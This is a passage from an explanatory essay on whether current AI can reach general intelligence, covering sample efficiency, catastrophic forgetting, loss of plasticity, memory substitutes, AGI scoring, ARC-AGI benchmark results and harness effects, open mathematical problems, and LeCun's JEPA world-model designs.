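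Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about human efficiency from planning and replay of this kind. Someone who rehearses a chess game mentally takes in nothing new while doing so, so the rehearsal replaces real experience. A machine can rehearse millions of games without giving up any real experience. Many systems look efficient only if we leave out their imagined practice. This is a fair objection to the comparison with people, though a developer with little data and plenty of compute can ignore it.

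### Learning from the prompt

Language models come closest to human efficiency when the examples are in their input. Google tested this in 2024 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, its Gemini 1.5 model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Using the same material makes this comparison much fairer than the ones in the table. But Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated examples and hardly any from its explanations, which suggests that the models weren't using the book the way a person would.

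The LessWrong post argues that a model can learn this quickly because pretraining has already given it rich concepts, so it only has to link a new word or rule to one of them. A child hearing "zebra" for the first time likewise already knows what animals and stripes are. On this account, the number of examples a learner needs depends mostly on what it already knows, and neural networks need many only when they start from scratch.

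Patel's main evidence against this is how AI companies spend money. They pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for tasks such as formatting a Word document, and the models then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less instruction. If models could learn any new skill from a few examples in the prompt, much of this spending would be unnecessary. Some of it presumably pays for speed and reliability, but the spending still suggests that learning from the prompt works less well for skills that take people months to learn.

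How much this matters depends on the task. Patel points out that a company can train a model inefficiently once and spread the cost over billions of uses, so common office work may not require a model that learns as efficiently as a human. The problem is harder where data is scarce. The forum post gives the example of psychotherapy, where few sessions are recorded because of privacy, and adds that many jobs keep changing after a worker has learned them.

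### Why released models stop learning

A model doesn't retain what it learns from its input once that input is gone. Some leading StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because opponents learned its habits by playing it repeatedly, while it couldn't learn theirs.

Developers keep weights fixed partly because one set can serve millions of people, and because a model that changed every day would need constant safety testing. Fixed weights also avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they trained a small network to add one to a number, then trained it to add two, and found that it could no longer add one.

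A network with two weights shows why this happens. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. For inputs (1, 1) it should output 1, and it learns the weights 0.5 and 0.5. It then trains only on inputs (1, 0), for which it should output 0. This training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged because its input was 0. Given (1, 1) again, the network now outputs 0.5 instead of 1. The network had enough capacity for both cases, since weights of 0 and 1 would have handled them, but nothing in the new training data made it preserve the old answer.

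Mixing old examples with new ones prevents this forgetting, and developers do so when they update a model. But retraining on a large sample of old data every time a user corrects a mistake would take far too much computation. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) proposed a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. The penalty reduces forgetting, but after enough tasks, few weights are left that can change freely.

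### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn new things. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) names this loss of plasticity, along with catastrophic forgetting, as a reason that current neural networks can't yet learn continually.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this declining ability to learn in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. They never retested it on earlier pairs, so forgetting couldn't affect the score. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which was no better than a network with no useful hidden layers.

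One cause is that some units stop responding. A unit that turns negative totals into zero can reach a state where its total is negative for every input. It then always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights make no difference, so training never adjusts those weights again. As more units stop responding, the network has fewer left to learn with. The remaining weights also tend to grow, which makes further changes less effective.

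Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It tracks how useful each unit is, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are. It regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the network's answers. New units aren't replaced for a while. If the method replaces one unit in 10,000 per update, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new one every ten updates. With this change, the network kept learning throughout the experiments.

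Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent (the method of small corrections) isn't enough for lasting learning, which also needs a random component. Their experiments show that standard training can fail badly, but other remedies weaken the claim that randomness is necessary. In their own tests, a penalty on large weights also reduced the problem considerably. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* found that networks without nonlinear units don't lose plasticity at all. It proposes units based on sines and cosines, which keep part of that advantage without random replacement.

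The experiments also used small networks, and language models may behave differently. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in language models, though. A model with 1 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse after fine-tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. That is a mild effect after so much training, so forgetting is probably the more urgent problem for language models.

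### Substitutes for lasting learning

The simplest substitute is a long input. The model keeps the exact wording of everything in it and can learn from it as it learned Kalamang. But attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 1,000 times longer takes about a million times as many comparisons. By Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens would hold about a month of what a person hears and reads. An AI agent writing 100 tokens a second would fill that space in under three hours. After that the software has to drop or summarise something, and the essay *Continual Learning* notes that whatever no longer fits is lost.

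External memory lasts longer, because software saves facts from a conversation in a database that persists between sessions. When a new question arrives, the software searches for entries with a similar meaning and adds them to the prompt. *Hippocampus* (2026) proposes a faster system of this kind and evaluates it partly by how long a search takes and how many tokens the model has to read. But the model gets only what the software saved and retrieved, and it is harder to store a sense of what makes a good report than a note that a client dislikes long ones.

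*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether such memory helps assistants follow users' preferences. Averaged over its results for four models, the scores were 2.8 without any memory, 2.8 with the memory tool Mem0, 2.7 with another tool, MemOS, and 4.2 with an idealised memory. The models could evidently use the right information when they had it, so the weakness was in saving and finding it.

Researchers can also let a model's weights change while it runs. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues built a model that trains briefly on predicting each stretch of text it reads before moving to the next. Its earlier training had prepared it to learn well from these updates. With 3 billion weights, it benefited from longer inputs as much as an ordinary transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times faster than the transformer on 128,000 tokens.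 But it was much worse at finding an exact detail in a long text, because it kept only a compressed version. It also reset its weights for each new text.

When a model keeps the changes, forgetting becomes a problem again. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

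Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, is meant to reduce forgetting by updating parts of a network at different rates. One group of weights might change every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and another every million. The fast weights pick up recent details, while the slow ones change too rarely for a single conversation to overwrite them. The network can still lose details if the fast weights replace them before the slow ones have learned them. The researchers' model, Hope, beat transformers of the same size on several tests, but the largest version had only about 1.3 billion weights.

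The leading models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, still have fixed weights and rely mainly on long inputs and external memory. Some narrower products keep training after release. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor described retraining its code-suggestion model on users' reactions several times a day. The learning lasts, but all users get the same updated model, and it learns which suggestions people accept, not what happened in a particular project.

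### A score of zero for memory

Long-term memory also stands out in the best-known attempt to give AGI a score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
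| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

To score on storage, a model has to do things like recall an address from earlier in the day or summarise a story it read yesterday. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, but not in storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and external search "capability contortions", which use a model's strengths to cover for a weakness.

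That judgement affects the score, because a model with a notes file can recall an address but passes only if the examiner allows the file. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition leaves the conditions for testing memory to the examiner. A rule against notes makes sense when testing a person's memory, but it is harder to justify for a finished product that includes a notes file. The stronger reason to keep the low score is that notes don't replace learning a skill.

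Equal weighting causes a different problem, because a system could score 90% with no lasting memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses stricter averages, in which strengths can't make up for a missing ability. With a geometric mean, a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth gets 63% instead of 90%, and a zero on any ability brings the total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

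No official score for a newer model seems to exist. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still used the old table. The total of 57% is therefore out of date, especially for reasoning and mathematics. The zero for storage may have changed less, because developers have improved how models use notes and long inputs but have not given released models a way to keep learning by updating their weights.

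### Added parts or a new core

Nearly all the remedies so far are additions to existing systems. Longer inputs and databases don't change the network, and updating weights after release uses the same small corrections as pretraining. Nested learning changes the architecture and the timing of updates but keeps the method of learning. Continual backpropagation comes closest to changing that method, because replacing units at random isn't a correction guided by error, but most of the learning still comes from ordinary training.

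Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They sort possible advances into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of pretrained transformers. They think that long-term memory needs a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, and that routine engineering can handle the other nine abilities. Khoja, who also worked on the AGI score, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. When AI Frontiers later reshared the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

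Sutton is less optimistic about added parts, and he and Khurram Javed have proposed an agent that learns continually from the start. Supporters of scaling can reply that AGI may not need to learn as people do. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects AGI at some point as models grow from about ten trillion weights to a quadrillion, even without a breakthrough in learning. The commenter expects such a system to still be slow to acquire deep skills, so it could count as AGI under a definition based on performance, but not under one based on acquiring skills.

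Storing what a model learns doesn't seem to be the obstacle. With a trillion weights stored at one byte each, a separate copy of the model would take a terabyte per user. A low-rank adapter, one of the additions Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for long-term memory, is much smaller. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin grids of numbers. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, two grids of 10,000 by 8 hold 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. At that ratio, each user's adapter would take about 1.6 gigabytes.

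The harder requirement is to turn months of experience into skill without damaging what the model already knows. Researchers could test this by giving a model a job for six months, with its notes and updates switched on, and then comparing it with a fresh copy given the same notes. If the experienced model handled new cases better and old ones just as well, adding a part to an existing system would have been enough to meet the requirement. None of the methods described here has passed such a test in a frontier model.

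## Solving problems unlike the training data

New problems are a better test of how well a system learns, because a system that has seen thousands of similar problems has little left to learn from the next one. Critics say language models do well only on familiar problems. They argue that a model interpolates, filling in answers between the examples it has seen, and fails when a problem falls outside them.

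### Copying numbers that end in 1

Gary Marcus has made this argument since the 1990s. In a 1998 paper, he described training small networks to copy binary numbers (for example, an input of 1010 should produce 1010). All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0. When he tested the networks on odd numbers, they got the last digit wrong, giving 1110 for 1111. People shown the same examples usually copy the last digit correctly.

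The networks failed because training adjusts a weight only when a signal passes through it. Every training example was an even binary number, so the last input digit was always 0. Training on even numbers, however many, could not change the weights leading out of that digit, and the last output unit learned only to stay off.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the problems a system is given later. Marcus considers it a central weakness of neural networks, including language models. His original example doesn't apply directly to transformers, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, and its induction heads can copy names that never appeared in training. His general concern is harder to dismiss, but it is also hard to test, because nobody can be sure which problems are unlike anything in trillions of tokens of training data.

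### Chollet's measure and a sample puzzle

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. As *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new problems differ from that experience. If one program reaches a given level of chess after 100 games and another needs 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided nobody built more chess knowledge into it.

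Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a sample puzzle with three demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids, and a test grid that the solver has to transform in the same way. Here is a made-up puzzle of that kind:

- In the first demonstration, a red square sits two cells above a blue bar. In the second grid it has moved down until it touches the bar.
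- In the next, a green L-shape sits four cells to the left of an upright blue bar, and it moves right until it touches.
- In the last, shapes on both sides of a bar move inwards.
- The test grid has a yellow shape three cells below a blue bar.

"Shapes move down" fits the first demonstration but not the second, and "shapes move two cells" doesn't fit the second either. "Shapes move towards the blue bar until they touch it" fits all three, so the yellow shape should move up three cells. Guessing is hopeless because a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colours has 10^100 possible answers. The solver needs no language or school knowledge, only ideas people pick up very early, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch.

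### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions of the benchmark. The launch paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports many of the early results. The table combines results from different hidden test sets and computing budgets, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Main method |
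|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% | Search through hand-written operations |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | about 5% | Larger pretrained model |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry | 53.5% | Brief training on each puzzle |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% and 87.5% | Long reasoning and repeated attempts |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | about 3% | Reasoning |
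| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% | Artificial puzzles and brief training on each puzzle |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Newer reasoning model |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Newer reasoning model |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Reasoning |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Newer reasoning model |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Newer reasoning model |
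| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Newer reasoning model |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | The same model with software that preserves its reasoning |

Making models larger did little by itself to improve scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet reported that they rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they couldn't reason before answering. This is the clearest recorded case of pretraining failing to produce an ability at an affordable cost.

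The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill", until one reproduced the demonstrations. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four, so the method soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. The 2024 entry used test-time training. It made extra examples from a puzzle's demonstrations, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and used them to adjust the network's weights before answering.

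In December 2024, Chollet reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper version cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same price per unit of compute, the other would have cost about $3,400, but ARC Prize later raised its estimate for that version to as much as $30,000. Chollet thought a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. The preview's results were impressive, but the last 12 points were expensive, and OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles.

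ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or use a shape as a symbol. More than 400 people tested them, and a puzzle took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The models that had mastered much of ARC-AGI-1 scored about 3%, so they had not acquired a general skill at grid puzzles. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% little more than a year later.

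Reasoning and refinement loops both contributed to that rise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops the defining theme of 2025. In such a loop, a system writes a program for the puzzle, runs it on the demonstrations and revises it to fix the errors. The same report describes networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining that were becoming competitive, so size evidently isn't the only way to do well on these puzzles.

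### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

Each level's score is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more in the total. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and an AI matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%, although it finished 60% of the levels. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean the AI solved 30% of the games.

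The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also reflects how the games were chosen. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two finished every level. The human baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

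The choice of human baseline affects even very low scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to a player nearer the middle, which raised the same model's score to 0.50%.

The best models were still far behind people at that point. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A much simpler system had won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58% on a few early games, using a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes it as a guided search that might come across a winning combination, which is closer to repeated trial than to understanding the games.

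### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's standard setup kept only Astra's own notes between moves, while the other, called the Provider Adapter, also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. The developer can also set how much the model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tested six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
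| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, the amount of reasoning made a large difference to the score, though Astra oddly did worse with low effort than with no reasoning. In the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. With no reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

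OpenAI had found a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC Prize's software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells, at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

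The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games, so they can't establish which model was better. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the hidden ones, and in the original setup Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

Chollet responded that general settings available to every paying developer are fair, while software built for the benchmark is not. That seems right. A person playing one of these games doesn't forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, though the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. Astra's 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $340 per hidden game, compared with about $475 for its 62.7% run with the standard setup and roughly $13 for a human attempt.

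### Scaling, added parts or training for the test

Supporters of each view can cite these results as evidence. Those who favour scaling can point out that the models improved and beat the tests. Those who favour the extension view can credit reasoning, refinement loops and software that keeps a record. A sceptic can say that developers trained their models on this kind of puzzle.

Changing one thing at a time helps to separate the first two explanations. In the standard setup, OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra in a few months, so most of that gain came from the model. Adding the adapter raised Astra's score to 99.9%, so the software also mattered a great deal. Neither comparison isolates the effect of scale, because the first involves several changes in training and the second changes only the software.

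Outside software can raise a model's score even further. The team behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% with Opus 5, which could search a log of the game and write and run scripts. But outside researchers normally have access only to the 25 public games, and ARC Prize has shown that a program can score 100% on those by replaying human moves. Strategies that people write after seeing a few games also may not help with the rest. In an earlier trial, software from a Duke University team raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

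*Schema* (2026) presents an agent that writes programs to model the public games. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This resembles the program search of 2020, except that the model wrote the operations itself instead of choosing from a list people had prepared.

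There is circumstantial but fairly strong evidence that models have been trained on puzzles similar to those in the first two versions of ARC. While solving a grid of bare numbers, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A random guess from ten colours would get both right about once in 90 tries. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, whether or not the aim was to beat the test.

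The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is more mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead credits better logical reasoning, and it deliberately made its hidden games unlike the public ones.

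A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games learns a new one faster, and that isn't cheating. But Chollet's definition of intelligence counts earlier experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside the game. Astra took about half as many actions as the human baseline on average, which shows that it needs little experience of a new game once trained. The result doesn't show that Astra is as efficient as a person when its training is also counted.

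The cause of the early failures is also disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. A person sees a picture, while a model typically gets thousands of numbers. ARC Prize had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 did well on some games in the same format once it had the Duke software. But that software also let the model write code to extract information from the grids, so it may have helped the model perceive the game as well as plan. If perception was the obstacle, the rise from 0.5% is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it looks.

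*PotARCin* (2026) applies a stricter test to ARC-AGI-1 by checking whether a model can put a rule it has inferred to closely related uses. A model that had matched a familiar pattern might produce the right grid but fail this test.

### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and says it had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-life problems lack.

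ARC Prize set out the limit before anyone passed the test, so it did not change its standard after the fact. Chollet's earlier view that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, recounted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, has held up less well. ARC Prize now accepts that reasoning models have some ability to handle new problems, but says that this depends on how much they know about the subject and on having had answers they could check in training. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* paper, people aren't limited in that way. That is partly true, since untrained people did solve these games, but a person who knows no chemistry doesn't reason well about chemistry either.

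### Open problems in mathematics

Unproved theorems in mathematics offer a different kind of evidence, because a model can't be trained on a proof that no one has found. The research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 lack this advantage, since the people who wrote them knew the answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI claims 98% for Astra, and Epoch AI reports 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, corrected after it found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

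For problems that really were open, Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2025 and 2026, and the evidence for them varies:

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Faster ways to multiply matrices | Anyone can check them by multiplying out |
| Proof that a fluid under an outside force can reach infinite speed in finite time, according to the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI's own paper |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve | "Candidate" refutations from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude |
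| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would limit how much quantum computers can speed up problems without special structure | Proposed, and written in Lean |
| Hundreds of manuscripts by an OpenAI model | Many written in Lean |

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. It removes most doubt about the logic, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. For instance, if the translation into Lean accidentally included the assumption that some number is both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of anything.

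OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts in October 2026. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, so the 722 papers should not all be counted as confirmed discoveries. Genewein and colleagues call the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis "candidates", so it would be premature to treat them as settled.

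Even a few confirmed proofs are hard to reconcile with the simplest claim, that models only retrieve or blend answers they have seen. They don't refute Marcus's broader argument about distribution shift, because a new proof may combine known methods in a new order, and developers can check answers and train on them more easily in mathematics than in any other subject. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines, but the same model scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish in minutes. Part of that gap is because Sol lost its reasoning between moves, but even when its reasoning was preserved, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

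### New methods and new concepts

Solving an open problem is also different from inventing the concepts needed to state it. Einstein's theory of gravity required a new way of thinking about space and time, and no amount of calculation with Newton's equations would have produced it. In the spring of 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described machines capable of this kind of innovation as "well outside our reach". The proofs announced since then don't clearly contradict that claim, because people posed the problems and had already defined most of the concepts in them.

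Demis Hassabis has suggested testing this by giving a system only what scientists knew around 1900 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity. Success would be very strong evidence that the system can do more than interpolate, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret because text from before 1900 is a small fraction of what current models train on. A model might fail for lack of training data, which would return the dispute to how much data these systems need.

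## Designs proposed to replace language models

Some well-known researchers think no language model will become generally intelligent, and several have started companies to build alternatives. Most of their designs would still keep much of current machine learning.

### Who doubts that scaling is enough

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever doubted the value of another hundredfold increase in scale. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer). His company, Safe Superintelligence, hasn't published a design, so outsiders have no system to test.

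Sam Altman said in a 2026 talk that he would bet there is another architecture to find. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as expecting "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus takes this as an admission that AGI needs major breakthroughs, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus's reading goes further than the quoted words, because someone can expect a better architecture and still think the current one would reach AGI at greater expense. Another step like the one from LSTMs to transformers would also fit the view that AGI would be an extension of existing machine learning.

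The most cited evidence of wider doubt is a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, quotes the survey's phrase as "scaling up current approaches", which covers all of current AI, although headlines such as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mention only language models.

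Answers to the question don't show whether someone holds the extension view or the replacement view, because a person who thinks a lasting memory is all that's missing would also answer "unlikely". The sample probably also leans towards doubt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies using them.

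The answers are also old, since AAAI published them in March 2025, when reasoning models had been available for about six months. Newer reasoning models have since solved most of ARC-AGI-2. The respondents may have been right about the approaches of early 2025 but underestimated how quickly developers would change them. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a follow-up discussion of AGI from that December, but we can't tell from a panel of experts how many of the 475 respondents changed their minds.

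### Predicting the gist instead of every detail

Yann LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he thinks real intelligence needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He also thinks such a model has to come largely from watching the world, which is why he compares a child's visual data with a chatbot's text.

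Predicting video directly is difficult because most of its detail is unpredictable. Suppose a pixel on a windblown leaf will be black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Its average squared error is 0.25, whereas guessing black or white would average 0.5. Over a whole picture, this produces blur, and the network uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

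LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers called a representation, and a second network does the same for a hidden part. A third network predicts the second representation from the first, and training reduces the error in that prediction. Because the networks don't have to predict the missing pixels, the representations can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

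Training could fail by making the first two networks give the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's researchers discourage this by not training the second network directly. Instead, its weights are a running average of the first network's. At each step, for example, they might keep 99.9% of their old value and take 0.1% from the first network's current weights. Other versions penalise representations that vary too little from one video to the next.

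To control a robot, the predictor also takes a proposed action as input. Suppose a picture of the goal is represented as (3, 1). The predictor outputs (1, 1) for pushing a cup and (3, 2) for lifting it. Adding up the differences gives distances of 2 and 1 from the goal, so the robot lifts the cup, looks again and makes a new plan. Real representations are much longer, and the robot compares many sequences of actions.

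Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta built such a system, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. That is very little robot data for such a result, but the tasks were short, and for the longer ones the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps.

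The evidence on physical understanding is mixed. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical law, for instance by making an object vanish. The system's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while a network that predicted pixels and several language models that accept video scored much closer to chance. On a harder set that Meta released later that year, most models did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect.

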